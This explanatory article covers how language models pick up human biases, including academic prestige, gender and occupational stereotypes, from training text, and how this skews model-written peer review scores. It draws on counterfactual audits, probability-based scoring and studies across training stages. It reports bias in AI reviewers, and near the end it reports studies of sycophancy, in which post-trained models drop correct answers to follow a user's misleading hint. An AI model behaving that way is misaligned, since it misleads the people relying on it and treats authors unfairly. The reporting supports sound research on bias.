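# Human biases that language models learn from text, and their effect when models judge research

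## Bias, unfairness and how a language model learns from text

A language model is a computer program that learns to produce text by training on an enormous body of human writing. Along with grammar and facts, it picks up the associations in that writing, including whom people tend to describe as competent, credible or important. A systematic tilt in a model's outputs that comes from these associations is an inherited bias. Researchers now use language models to review papers, rank them and recommend them to readers, so inherited bias can affect whose work gets published and read.

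In one test, Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025), in *Justice in Judgment*, had Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, an older and small Google model, review the same text under different author lines. The text was FastAttention, a paper on running a core computation of language models on less powerful chips. When the author line named the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), the model scored the paper 7 out of 10. When it named Savannah State University, a lower-ranked American university, the score was 6, and the review included the remark that the affiliation "raises a flag for potential lack of resources and expertise". The team named the invented author either Liam Smith or Olivia Johnson for both universities, so a foreign-sounding name cannot explain the gap.

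One pair of scores proves little about models in general. The team picked this example because the review mentioned the university, and it also printed cases with the opposite result. QwQ-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, gave a paper on three-dimensional scans a 7 with MIT and an 8 with Savannah State, and its reasoning included a guess that this might be the authors' first submission to a leading venue. Across 252 papers and nine models, the scores favoured the highly ranked universities overall. The method, called a counterfactual audit, changes one attribute, keeps everything else fixed and compares the outputs, which isolates the effect of that attribute. The model gave its single most probable answer each time instead of drawing one at random, so little besides the author line could account for a difference.

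In peer review, researchers read a manuscript and advise a journal or conference on whether to publish it. In single-blind review, the reviewer knows who the authors are, but they don't know who the reviewer is. In double-blind review, neither side knows who the other is. Macharla Vasu and colleagues imitated single-blind review. Their prompt contained the title, one author's name and institution, the abstract and the full paper, with instructions to write a short, highly critical review and give a whole-number rating from 1 to 10. A double-blind version would leave out the author line, but this may not hide the authors completely, since the model could have been trained on a public draft that names them.

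### How prediction teaches associations

Developers train a language model in two broad stages, and the first and longest is pretraining. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) explains the procedure for non-technical readers. The software hides the rest of a passage, and the model predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The software then computes a loss, a number that is higher when the model gave the actual next token a lower probability. It adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the model would give that token a slightly higher probability. Pretraining repeats this across trillions of tokens. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the token the model is trying to predict.

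The model does not predict one word. It spreads probability over its whole vocabulary. After the words "The study found that", in Barolo's illustration, a model might give 8% to "participants", 6% to "women", 5% to "men", 3% to "students" and smaller amounts to thousands of other tokens. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model had given to the token that actually followed:

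loss = −ln P(next token | text so far)

If the next word is "participants", the loss is −ln 0.08, or about 2.53. If the model had given the word a probability of 50%, the loss would have been about 0.69.

This rule pushes a model towards the frequencies in its training text. Suppose a corpus contains many sentences that name a famous laboratory and then judge its work, calling it "excellent" in 70 cases out of 100 and "weak" in the other 30. A model that gives each word 50% has an average loss of 0.693. Giving them 70% and 30% lowers the loss to 0.611, the minimum for any split, while exaggerating to 90% and 10% raises it to 0.765. Training does not check whether the laboratory deserved the praise. The writers may have been responding to good work or merely deferring to a well-known name, but either habit makes the next word easier to predict, so learning it lowers the model's loss.

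Although the task is simple, a model must learn a great deal to do it well. In *The Persona Selection Model*, an essay from the AI company Anthropic, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out that a model can correctly continue a worked solution to 347 × 28 only if it has learned how multiplication works. To continue a debate on a web forum, it needs some representation of the participants' goals, dispositions and writing styles. By the same reasoning, a model needs some representation of referees to predict the next sentence of a referee's report, and if referees tend to trust certain institutions, a model that has learned this predicts their reports better. This application to peer review is an inference from how pretraining works, and Marks and colleagues do not discuss it.

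Outsiders cannot find out how often authors and institutions appear in the training text of most commercial models because, as Barolo notes, companies such as Google, OpenAI and Anthropic usually keep the detailed composition of their data private. The Allen Institute for AI, a research organisation in Seattle, does publish its data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a pretraining mix of 5.93 trillion tokens, of which 76.1% come from web pages, 13.6% from academic documents and another 0.86% from preprints that keep their mathematical notation. The team filtered the academic documents for personal information but deliberately left authors' names and employers in research papers, reasoning that researchers intend such papers for the public. The mix therefore contains many examples of names and institutions next to research.

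The mix is also not a representative sample of what people have written. Ettinger and colleagues kept only English text from the web. They scored web pages for quality with an automatic classifier, then repeated the best-scoring pages and dropped the worst. In their example, the top 5% appear seven times and the bottom 40% not at all. Such choices improve the model, but they also give some people's writing more weight than others'. Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, relays an older argument by Emily Bender and colleagues that participation on the web, data collection and filtering all favour views that already dominate, so a larger corpus is not necessarily more representative.

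Post-training turns a pretrained model, which only continues text, into an assistant that answers requests. In the version that Türkoğlu describes, from OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022, people first write good answers, and the model learns to produce similar ones. People then rank several of the model's answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict those rankings. Finally, the language model generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more probable. Recent recipes, such as the one for Olmo 3, add rewards for tasks with checkable answers, such as those in mathematics and programming.

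Post-training may not remove the biases a model learned in pretraining. For the largest InstructGPT models, it took less than 2% of the computation used to pretrain GPT-3, though even a short stage can change a model's answers a great deal. InstructGPT showed no significant improvement over GPT-3 on two tests of gender and other social bias, according to Türkoğlu. The roughly 40 people who wrote and ranked the answers were mostly English speakers and did not represent everyone the model would affect, so their preferences could also introduce bias. These results are old, and developers have changed their methods since. Marks and colleagues offer a more general reason to expect biases to persist. Researchers who compare a model's internal representations before and after post-training find that most still stand for similar concepts, which fits the view that post-training selects and refines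 behaviour the model could already produce. An association could therefore plausibly survive post-training, although this evidence does not show that any particular one does.

### A score is also a prediction

A model that reviews a paper produces its score in the same way as any other token. Before it writes "7", it has given some probability to every number on the scale. The usual practice is to take the most probable number, which Macharla Vasu and colleagues call the hard rating. Their soft rating is the average of all the possible scores, with each score r weighted by its probability:

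soft rating = Σ r × P(r)

In a made-up example, a model rates a paper under two different author lines. Under the first, it gives 10% probability to a score of 6, 55% to 7 and 35% to 8. Under the second, it gives 35% to 6, 55% to 7 and 10% to 8. The hard rating, which is the most probable score, is 7 both times, so an editor who saw only that number would conclude that the author line made no difference. But the soft ratings, which average the scores by probability, are 7.25 and 6.75. This is a hidden bias, meaning one that appears in a model's probabilities or indirect choices but not in its stated answers. *TrustJudge* (2025) makes the more general point that picking the most probable score maps different probability distributions to the same number.

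Research on models that judge other models' answers suggests that these small differences carry information and are not just noise. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared the most probable score with the average on two collections of answer pairs for which people had already marked the better answer. The average agreed with the human choice more often in 92 of 120 comparisons. On one of the collections, OpenAI's GPT-4o gave both answers the same most probable score in 17% of pairs. In those tied pairs, the average still picked the human favourite with 72% accuracy, compared with 50% for random guessing. Liu, James and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeMoE*, also found that soft scoring usually works better than hard scoring. None of these experiments involved research papers, but they make it harder to dismiss a gap that appears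 only in soft ratings.

Wang and colleagues found that a model spreads its probability less widely across the possible scores if it writes out its reasoning first, because the score then follows from one line of argument. The reviewing models in *Justice in Judgment* also write their comments before scoring, and the soft rating holds those comments fixed at their most probable wording. It therefore captures only the uncertainty that remains in the final number. Two soft ratings will also nearly always differ by at least a small fraction, so the size of a gap matters as much as its direction.

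### Bias and unfairness as a mismatch

So far "bias" has meant a tilt, without saying what a score tilts away from. Dai, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Bias and Unfairness in Information Retrieval Systems*, give a formal answer. Their paper is a survey of information retrieval, the field that covers search engines and recommendation systems, and of what changes there when language models come in. In their notation a user supplies an input Q, made up of a request T and optionally a personal profile U and a history of past interactions H. The system f returns a result R̂ = f(Q). The result that the system should have returned is R. Taken over all users, the results follow a distribution P(R̂), and the targets follow a distribution P(R). Bias and unfairness are then the same formal problem:

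P(R̂) ≠ P(R)

Bias and unfairness differ in their target, P(R). For bias, P(R) ideally represents objective and factual reality, while for unfairness it is subjective and changes with the human values and social contracts it reflects. An output can therefore match one target but not the other. Suppose a search for scholars in some field returns 80 men and 20 women, and the field has the same composition. The result is factually accurate, but someone who thinks a search engine should give women and men equal visibility can still call it unfair.

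The formula is an inequality, so it doesn't give the size of the mismatch. Anyone who wants to measure bias must add a measure of distance and decide where the target comes from. *SPRec* (2024), a study of recommendation with language models, adopts the mismatch definition and estimates the target from the categories of items in its training data. This is practical, but it treats past choices as the standard, so any skew in those choices becomes part of what counts as correct. Read literally, the formula also compares only overall distributions. Suppose two papers deserve an 8 and a 6, and a model gives the first a 6 and the second an 8. The distribution of scores is exactly right, but both papers have the wrong score, so for peer review the comparison has to be made paper by paper.

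Dai and colleagues follow the problem through three stages at which language models enter a retrieval system:

- In **data collection**, text written by models joins the documents that the system searches.
- In **model development**, language models improve parts of the system or replace it by generating the answer directly.
- In **result evaluation**, language models judge the system's output in place of human assessors, who are expensive and whose judgements are hard to reproduce.

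The survey sorts fifteen types of problem across these stages, nine of bias and six of unfairness. Some of the biases, such as a preference for model-written text or for answers in a certain position, have no obvious source in human prejudice.

The survey does trace unfairness back to human text. One cause is content that demeans particular groups, which is in the training data for historical and cultural reasons or because another model generated it. The other is imbalance in the data, where some groups and perspectives hardly appear and what does appear can perpetuate old stereotypes. For example, a corpus might contain nothing unkind about the University of Gondar in Ethiopia, one of the lower-ranked institutions in *Justice in Judgment*, but include so few examples of good research from there that a model learns to connect good research with other places. The survey also cites studies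 in which models produced discriminatory content based on indirect signs of identity, such as names and email addresses, both of which often appear on the first page of a paper.

"Bias" also has older meanings that are easy to confuse with this one. Statistical bias is the average difference between an estimate and the true value, which repeating the measurement does not remove. Social bias is a systematic difference in how people, or the systems they build, treat or portray members of different groups. Cognitive bias is a regular way in which human judgement departs from a standard of sound reasoning, such as giving too much weight to the first number one hears. A lower score for Savannah State could be all three at once: an error in estimating quality, a disadvantage for a group of researchers, and a copy of a mental shortcut that human reviewers take.

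### The manuscript as an item

Dai and colleagues distinguish fairness to a system's users from fairness to the items it handles. User fairness is based on equality, so the system should give all users the same treatment and resources and serve them equally well. Item fairness is based on distributive justice, the principle that resources should be distributed according to need, so a fair system gives "weaker items" more opportunities, such as exposure in a list of results.

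In peer review, the user is the editor or programme committee that asks for an assessment, and the item is the manuscript and its author. But a researcher who asks a model for comments on a draft is a user, and would suffer user unfairness if the model gave worse advice to people from little-known universities. When a conference has a model score submissions, the author is on the item side and may not know that a model was involved.

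The survey's definition of item fairness fits review scores badly. A recommendation system can share out exposure, and a good paper that few people know may well deserve more of it. But a review score is a judgement, and few people would want a reviewer to raise the score of a poor paper because it is poor. "Weaker" is also ambiguous, since it could equally well describe the paper, the author's reputation or the university's budget. A counterfactual audit tests something closer to the survey's rule for users, which is equal treatment regardless of who is asking. Applied to items, this rule requires that the same manuscript receive the same score whoever wrote it. One can accept this requirement and still reject extra credit for disadvantaged authors.

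### Which target should a score match?

To call a score biased in the survey's sense, one needs to know the score that objective fact would support, and for most of what reviewers judge, nobody knows it. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) classifies common review criteria by whether a reliable right answer exists when reviewers must decide, and finds that one exists for only a narrow subset. Whether a paper covers the earlier literature well enough, for example, depends on what the reviewer happens to know and how long they search. For other criteria, reviewers cannot observe the necessary evidence during review. Researchers who need true scores therefore have to create them artificially. *From Authors to Reviewers* (2025), which tests ways of correcting reviewers' ratings, generates true scores for 6,538 submissions in a simulation modelled on a 2023 machine-learning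 conference.

The average score from human reviewers, the obvious substitute, is not a consistent measure either. *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (2026) examines 48,800 papers with known decisions and argues that the same score means different things in different areas. The difference between areas remained after adjusting for visible features of the reviews, such as their length, the reviewers' confidence and how far they disagreed, although the statistical evidence was moderate (p = 0.019) and private committee discussions might explain part of the difference. A more serious problem with using human scores as the target is that they can be biased themselves. If human reviewers favour famous institutions, a model that reproduces their scores perfectly will also reproduce that favouritism.

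A counterfactual audit partly makes up for the missing list, because it can reveal an error without anyone knowing the correct score. If a paper's quality lies in its content alone, FastAttention has one correct score, and a model that gives it 7 when it is attributed to MIT and 6 when it is attributed to Savannah State must be wrong at least once. But the audit doesn't show which score is wrong. If the paper deserved a 5, the Savannah State version received the more accurate score, and the MIT version received an undeserved bonus.

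The argument depends on its first assumption, which a critic can deny. Reviewers cannot check everything in a paper, and they rarely rerun the experiments, for instance. If researchers at some institutions made fewer errors that a reader cannot detect, the affiliation would be evidence about the paper, and a model that used it might estimate quality more accurately on average. By the survey's definitions, such a score could be unbiased because it is closer to the facts, yet unfair because it lowers an author's score for other people's record. Data could show whether some institutions do make fewer of these errors, but whether that would justify using affiliation is a question of values that no audit of scores can settle. It is therefore best to treat equal scores for equal manuscripts as a fairness target, and the gap in the FastAttention case as a breach of it, unless someone can show that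 the two versions differed in true quality.

The survey collects other people's findings on search, recommendation and the evaluation of generated text, and contains no experiment on peer review. Macharla Vasu and colleagues cite it once, in their introduction, as one of six works supporting the statement that language models carry implicit biases from their training data. Their measurements use the counterfactual design without the P(R̂) and P(R) notation. They show that the author line changed the scores, but not that text the models had read caused the change. For the claim that the biases come from training data, the audit relies on the cited literature.

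## How associations in human text become model knowledge

An association begins as words that appear near each other. If people often write "rigorous" near the name of one university and rarely near the name of another, their text links the first university with rigour, even if nobody wrote that it is better. A model trained to predict this text can predict it better by learning the link.

### Measuring a link between two words

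Researchers often measure such a link with pointwise mutual information (PMI). It compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(u, v) = log₂ [ P(u, v) / (P(u) × P(v)) ]

In the simplest version, one divides a corpus into short stretches of text called windows. P(u) is the share of windows that contain the word u, P(v) is the share that contain v, and P(u, v) is the share that contain both.

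In an invented corpus of 1,000,000 windows, University A appears in 2,000 windows and "rigorous" appears in 5,000, or 0.5%. If the two were unrelated, "rigorous" would appear in about 0.5% of A's windows, which is 10. They actually appear together in 40 windows, four times as many as expected by chance, so the PMI is log₂(4) = 2. University B appears in only 200 windows, so 1 window with both would be expected by chance. The corpus has exactly 1, so the ratio is 1 and the PMI is 0. B's name gives no clue as to whether "rigorous" is nearby, even though nobody has written anything bad about B.

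The value for B is fragile because it depends on a single window. A second window would raise the PMI to 1, and removing the first would lower it to minus infinity. Researchers can add 1 to each count, which keeps the result finite but doesn't make it more reliable. PMI also ignores grammar, so a complaint that A's work is not rigorous strengthens the link between A and "rigorous" as much as a compliment does.

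### How prediction stores the link

Training rewards a model for learning the link because the link improves its predictions. In the same example, 2% of the windows that mention A contain "rigorous", compared with 0.5% in the whole corpus, and PMI is the logarithm of that ratio. A model that ignores the university gives the word a probability of 0.5%, while one that has learned the link gives it 2%. This lowers the loss by ln 4, or about 1.39, when the word appears, and raises it very slightly when it does not. Averaged over all of A's windows, with each window treated as one yes-or-no prediction, the loss falls by about 0.013. Pretraining accumulates a vast number of such small reductions. A model can't reduce its loss this way for B, because 0.5% is already the right estimate.

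Each gain comes from a small change to the parameters. The link remains in them after training, when the model no longer has access to the text, though no single parameter holds an entry such as "A: rigorous". When the model reads A's name, successive layers of calculation turn it into long lists of numbers, called activations, which affect the probabilities of the words that follow. The model also uses the rest of the passage, so A's name could make "rigorous" more likely in a referee's report without doing so in a story about A's football team.

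Researchers first studied stored associations in word embeddings, an older and simpler technique that gives each word one fixed list of numbers. Words that people use in similar contexts get similar lists. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, *Science*, 2017) found these biases with the Word Embedding Association Test, which compares distances between lists, for example to check whether women's names are closer than men's to words about family. The test needs no human judgement of the model's output because it measures only the lists, but this is also its weakness. *How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) reviews later criticism that such internal measures may not correlate strongly with a model's behaviour in practical tasks, and that attempts to correct embeddings may only move the bias around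 inside them.

Modern models are harder to inspect, but researchers can still find traces of a corpus in them. Mahran and Simbeck (2025), in *GPT and Prejudice*, trained a small model only on 37 novels by ten women of the late eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, about 7.6 million tokens. They then used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that re-express a model's activations as a larger set of units. Only a few units are active at a time, which makes each one easier to interpret. Using 665 short prompts labelled for themes such as marriage, wealth and duty, they found 4 units that responded selectively to a theme in the first layer and 147 in the seventh of eight layers. Gender and kinship were the most prominent themes, as expected from these novels. Most of the units were weak detectors, with an average precision of about 0.23, where 1 would be perfect. A unit's response to a theme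 also doesn't prove that the unit affects what the model writes.

### When a model acquires its biases

To find out when associations form, researchers need copies of a model saved at different points in its training, called checkpoints. Yahia, Zhou and colleagues tested more than 780 checkpoints in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026). Most came from Olmo 2, an earlier open model from the Allen Institute for AI, in sizes of 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters, and from Pythia, a family of open models built for studying training.

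The team measured bias with two collections of sentence pairs, CrowS-Pairs (1,677 pairs in its revised English version) and StereoSet (2,106). The sentences in a pair differ in a word or two, such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent" in place of "lazy". The test compares the probabilities that the model gives to the two sentences, adjusted for length. The bias score is the percentage of pairs in which the stereotyped sentence is more probable, so a score of 50% means no overall preference.

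The smallest Olmo 2 model acquired most of its bias early in pretraining. Its CrowS-Pairs score was 46.1% before training, 54.9% after about 0.5% of pretraining and 58.1% after 6.8%. The score rose only to 59.7% by the end of pretraining and was the same after all of post-training. Yahia and colleagues conclude that this model acquired its bias within that first 6.8%, and they found a similar early rise in the other models they followed.

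The change in these scores during training is more informative than their level. An untrained model cannot have learned religious stereotypes, yet it preferred the stereotyped sentence in only 21% of the religion pairs, so something in the wording of the sentences must produce that number. By the end of pretraining, the score had more than doubled, to 43%. Because this is still below 50%, a reader who saw only the final score might conclude that the model leaned against religious stereotypes.

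Yahia and colleagues suggest that stereotypes appear early because they are frequent word combinations, which a model learns the same way it learns ordinary language. In the smallest Olmo 2 model, the CrowS-Pairs score rose with the ability to predict the last word of a story passage, with a correlation of 0.90 across 40 pretraining checkpoints. But two quantities that both grow during training will correlate, whatever makes them grow.

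A better test compares different sentence pairs at the same checkpoint. For each pair, the team calculated how much more strongly the corpus linked the group with the stereotyped word than with the alternative:

Δ = PMI(Italy, lazy) − PMI(Italy, diligent)

They counted two words as occurring together if one was within 40 words of the other, and estimated the counts from samples of each model's training text. Then they tested whether the model tended to prefer the stereotype in pairs with a higher Δ, after adjusting for word frequency and sentence length. They found no such relationship before training. From step 2,000 onwards, it was positive and statistically significant on both collections of pairs and in both models they examined, the 1-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 2 and Pythia. In Olmo 2, it persisted through post-training.

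This is the expected result if models learn stereotypes from co-occurrence, and the adjustment rules out the simplest alternative, that models favor common words. But it is still only a correlation. Words that occur near each other also tend to be related in meaning and to come from the same kinds of writing, and the model could have learned any of these relationships.

### Changing the training text

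To show that the text causes the bias, researchers have to change the text and train again. *Pythia* (2023), which introduced the model family of that name, did this in a case study on reducing gender bias. The team took checkpoints from before the end of pretraining and repeated the rest with the gender of pronouns swapped in the text. For the model with 1.4 billion parameters, one version of the experiment covered the last 63 billion tokens, or 21% of pretraining. The team then tested the original and retrained models on CrowS-Pairs and on WinoBias, a test of which pronoun a model connects with an occupation. Both models saw the same data in the same order except for the swapped pronouns, so a difference between their results isolates the effect of the swap.

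The design is strong, but swapping pronouns is a very simple change that alters only who a sentence is about. An equivalent for research might swap university names wherever they occur, but that would also make many true statements about campuses, founders and prizes false.

Leaving out whole sources is a cruder intervention. Yahia and colleagues compared 25 models with 1 billion parameters each that differed only in their pretraining data. Removing Reddit, a large discussion forum, moved gender scores closer to 50% on both collections, but moved race scores in opposite directions on the two. The overall CrowS-Pairs score hardly changed, from 56.2% to 56.3%. Mixing two corpora also gave unpredictable results. Models trained on only one of them scored 61.0% and 61.9% on StereoSet, while a model trained on a mixture of 25% the first corpus and 75% the second scored 63.5%.

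The effect of filtering for text quality depended on the corpus. Models trained on only the top 10% of documents, as ranked by one automatic classifier, scored 3.7 percentage points higher on CrowS-Pairs for one corpus and 1.9 points lower for another. The largest reduction came from a much stricter filter, which kept about 3% of a corpus based on a classifier for educational value. It lowered the CrowS-Pairs score from 59.2% to 52.0%, well beyond the margin of error of either figure, although the StereoSet score fell by only 2 points. The choice of training text can therefore affect measured bias a great deal, even though removing a source with a bad reputation may have little effect.

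Small differences between recipes might be due to chance in training. Developers start a model from random parameters and show it the data in a random order, both determined by a number called the seed. Yahia and colleagues compared ten Pythia models with 410 million parameters that differed only in their seeds. Overall CrowS-Pairs scores ranged over 3.9 percentage points, compared with 7.8 across the 25 recipes. For stereotypes about physical appearance, the range was 19.4 points, but that category has only 72 pairs, so the range amounts to 14 pairs. Because each recipe had just one seed, a difference of one or two points between recipes is weak evidence that the data had an effect.

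### Gender and occupation from corpus to assistant

Sentence pairs test which wording a model assigns a higher probability, but people use models to write whole passages. Thaler and colleagues therefore traced one association, between gender and occupation, from a training corpus to model output. They studied the first Olmo model with 7 billion parameters and its training corpus, Dolma. For each of 220 occupations, they sampled 100,000 documents and counted words such as "she" and "him" in sentences that mentioned the occupation. They then had three versions of the model each write roughly a million texts about the same occupations: the pretrained model, a version trained further on example answers, and a version then trained on choices between answers made by people or models.

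Only 28 of the 220 occupations occurred more often with female than with male terms in the corpus. "Homemaker" had the highest female share, at 84.8%. The pretrained model exaggerated the imbalance. The female share in its texts was on average 8.5 percentage points lower than in the corpus. Thaler and colleagues report a strong correlation across occupations, so the jobs most linked with men in the corpus were generally those the model's texts linked with men. Post-training reversed the average difference, raising the female share above that in the corpus. The table shows the difference between the female share in the models' texts and in the corpus, in percentage points.

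| Occupations | Pretrained model | After example answers | After preference training |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Life and social science | −5.4 | +31.6 | +51.8 |
| Education and libraries | −4.6 | +20.1 | +39.4 |
| Construction | −7.3 | +4.9 | +10.0 |
| Average | −8.5 | +10.5 | +27.1 |

Post-training changed the science row, which includes researchers, physicists and historians, the most. Construction changed far less, so although the final model made women more common in most jobs than they are in the real workforce, it still associated some jobs with men.

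Some of the reversal may come from differences in the prompts. A model without post-training doesn't reliably follow requests, so the team gave the pretrained model openings to complete, such as "On a typical day, the plumber", and asked the other two versions to describe a person. The team also discarded texts that mentioned both genders or neither. Varying the prompt had little effect within each version, but switching from openings to requests could still have had an effect.

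Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, found a similar shift in the newer Olmo 3 with 7 billion parameters. They gave the model a person's occupation and education but no gender, had it write a short story about the person, and used a second model to identify the character's gender. The second model was right in 90.5% of the stories where the gender was already known. Compared with the pretrained model, the odds of a female character were 2.31 times as high after training on example answers, 2.77 times after preference training and 3.14 times after training on tasks with checkable answers. If half of the pretrained model's characters had been women, odds 3.14 times as high would raise the share to about 76%. The differences between occupations persisted here too.

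Co-occurrence in the post-training data does not explain this shift. Gadhia and colleagues counted only 7.7% more female than male terms in the example answers for Olmo 3, which they consider too small a difference to explain it, and most of the 15 occupations they tested appeared there mainly with men. Thaler and colleagues found that 61% of the gendered terms in their example answers were male. In the preference data, the answers that the training rewarded were less skewed towards men than the answers it discouraged. A model might learn from this contrast to write about women more often, even though men are in the majority in both sets.

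When Gadhia and colleagues stated the person's gender, post-training also made stories about men more varied in content, by 0.69 to 0.99 standard deviations depending on the stage. Stories about women became only slightly more varied after the first stage (0.27), and later the difference from the pretrained model was no longer significant. Average shares would not show this, because a model can mention a group more often and still write about its members more uniformly.

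### Is pretraining or post-training the source?

If post-training can reverse an average, it may also replace the underlying associations. Yahia and colleagues tested this with activation patching, which identifies the activations a behaviour depends on. They first gave a model both sentences of a pair and measured how strongly it preferred the stereotyped one. They then added random noise to the name of the group ("Italy" in the example above), which weakened the preference. Finally, they repeated the noisy run but restored one original activation. If the preference returned, that activation had helped produce it.

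Before post-training, Olmo 2's preference for gender stereotypes was 0.241, measured as a difference in average log-probability per token. Noise reduced it to 0.145. Restoring the activation at the group's name in the first layer recovered 70% of the loss, bringing the preference back to about 0.21. After post-training, the preference was slightly stronger, at 0.261, and the same restoration recovered 69% of the loss.

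The team then put activations from the pretrained model into the assistant, and vice versa. In all three model families (Olmo 2, Meta's Llama 3.2 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5), doing this at the group's name in the first layer recovered about as much of the preference as using the model's own activations. The shares recovered differed by at most 0.024, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Yahia and colleagues conclude that post-training largely preserves the representations behind these biases and changes their strength only modestly. For stereotypes about professions, the preference grew by 14% in Olmo 2 and 10% in Qwen2.5, and fell by 9% in Llama 3.2, though that decrease could be due to chance.

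Two details limit this conclusion. In the gender example, 60% of the preference remained after noise was added, so much of it may come from the competing words themselves rather than their link to the group, unless the model could still recognise the name through the noise. Also, these models are small, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and post-training hardly changed those parameters. In Olmo 2, the similarity between corresponding parameters before and after post-training was 0.995, where 1 means they point in the same direction. We would expect activations from two models this similar to be interchangeable. Longer or more intensive post-training might rearrange more of the model.

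Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, exchanged the post-training data of two models and studied 32 cognitive biases, including anchoring, in which an irrelevant number affects a decision. To test for anchoring, they asked a model what percentage to allocate for some purpose, once with a neutral prompt and once with a prompt that began by asking whether it intended to allocate more than 74%. The model got a positive bias score if its answers were higher with the second prompt.

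The experiment used two pretrained models, Olmo with 7 billion parameters and T5, an older Google model, with 11 billion, along with the collection of example answers that belonged to each. The team trained each model on each collection and repeated each of the four combinations with three random seeds. If biases come from the example answers, models trained on the same collection should have similar biases, and if they come from pretraining, models with the same pretrained starting point should.

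Pretraining mattered more than the example answers used in later training. Itzhak and colleagues represented each model by its 32 bias scores and measured how well different groupings separated the models. On a scale from −1 to 1, grouping by pretrained model scored 0.104, by example answers 0.028, and at random 0.014. The same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had trained on either Olmo's collection or ShareGPT.

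Although the ordering is clear, 0.104 is a low score, so even models from the same starting point differed considerably. Olmo and T5 also have different architectures and sizes, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of these from the effect of the training text. To save computation, the team trained only a small set of additional parameters, which probably makes it harder for the example answers to override what the models had already learned.

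A model can also have a bias without showing it. On a test of whether a believable conclusion makes a model more willing to accept an argument, T5 scored −0.03 after pretraining, which is almost no bias, and 0.50 after its usual post-training. Itzhak and colleagues explain such cases by proposing that pretraining creates a latent bias, which later training brings out. This fits the exchange, in which most models kept the direction of bias typical of their pretrained starting point. But the latent bias is an inference, and someone who looked only at T5's two scores would have concluded that post-training caused the bias on this test.

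Some of this behaviour does seem to come from post-training. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions that they could answer correctly, then added a misleading cue, such as the user mentioning a belief that the answer is C. They counted how often each model switched from the correct answer to the suggested one. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters did so about 5,950 times after post-training but only 11 times before it. In three other families, the pretrained model switched only 1% to 4% as often as its post-trained version. These are counts, not rates, and a pretrained model may have had fewer correct answers to switch from, but that could hardly explain such large differences.

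The activations showed a similar pattern. A signal that distinguished cases in which the model gave in from cases in which it resisted was three to five times as strong after post-training. Qwen2.5 was the exception, since its pretrained version switched even more often than the assistant. According to Gupta and colleagues, its developers had used post-trained models to filter some of the pretraining data and to write some of it. This might explain the difference, though the experiment could not test this. Qwen2.5's training also shows that pretraining and post-training are no longer sharply separate, because text written by assistants can enter the pretraining data of later models.

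Different kinds of bias come from different stages of training. Preferences between stereotyped sentences appear early in pretraining and change little afterwards. Post-training can shift how often a model writes about a group while leaving much of the pattern between occupations intact. It also seems to create most of the tendency to follow a misleading hint. An author's university could influence a model's review through both stages. The model may have learned during pretraining to associate the university with good or bad work, and post-training may have made it more likely to let a detail in the prompt change its answer. An audit that changes only the author line measures the combined effect.

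### From gender and occupation to academic prestige

This work covers gender, race and occupation, so the claim that models also learn academic prestige from text is an inference. The inference is reasonable because the training rule is the same for every word, and some corpora, such as Olmo 3's, contain many papers that list their authors' names and employers.

However, the link could be weaker or take a different form for university names than for pronouns. "She" and "he" appear very often in a corpus, but a small university may appear rarely, and mostly in addresses, lists and news items that contain no judgment of its research. This is why the invented University B had a PMI of 0. A model might then have learned no association between B and research quality, and rely on other clues, such as the university's country or the language of its name.

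Academic text could also signal prestige without any words of praise. Papers from famous institutions may attract more citations, news coverage and discussion, and a model could learn to connect an institution with importance from these alone. Measuring the PMI between an institution's name and a word like "rigorous" would miss this connection. The CVs that a model invents for academics can show which universities it connects with success, but they do not identify the text it learned the connection from.

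The findings are also limited by the size of the models tested. Yahia and colleagues used models of at most 13 billion parameters, and the other experiments described here used models of at most 11 billion. The strongest current models are far more capable and go through different post-training. They might represent a university's reputation in more detail, including how far it depends on the field, or they might judge a paper's content better and so need the author line less. Results from small models do not establish which is more likely. Preferences between ready-made sentences do not establish it either, because an assistant can give neutral answers despite biased associations, and reviewing a paper involves reading thousands of words about the work itself.

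Researchers could test this directly with an open model. They could count how often each university's name appears near words that evaluate research, and check whether these counts predict the gaps in a counterfactual audit of the same model. They could then repeat part of pretraining with the names of two universities swapped only in passages that judge research. If the gap between the two universities shrank or reversed, that would show the judgements in the text helped cause it. Running the audit before and after post-training would show how much each stage contributes to the gap.

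## From hidden association to decision

A model shows explicit bias when it openly expresses a prejudice, for example by agreeing that women are bad at managing people. Hidden bias appears only in the probabilities the model assigns or in its indirect choices. Psychologists similarly distinguish what people say about a group from how they behave towards it, and call the less visible part implicit bias. For example, a manager may sincerely support equal opportunity and still keep asking the women on the team to take the minutes.

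A model can reject a stereotype when asked about it and still act on it, because training doesn't guarantee consistent answers across different prompts. A question that spells out a stereotype is easy to recognise, so post-training can teach a model to reject the stereotype there. A request to divide two tasks between Ben and Julia doesn't look like a test of prejudice, so the model may rely on associations from pretraining, which post-training seems to leave largely in place. This explanation is plausible but not established.

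### Two tests for hidden bias

In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) began with standard bias tests, which GPT-4 passed almost perfectly. For example, when a question gave too little information to choose between two people, GPT-4 said so 98% of the time. The team then designed two indirect tests.

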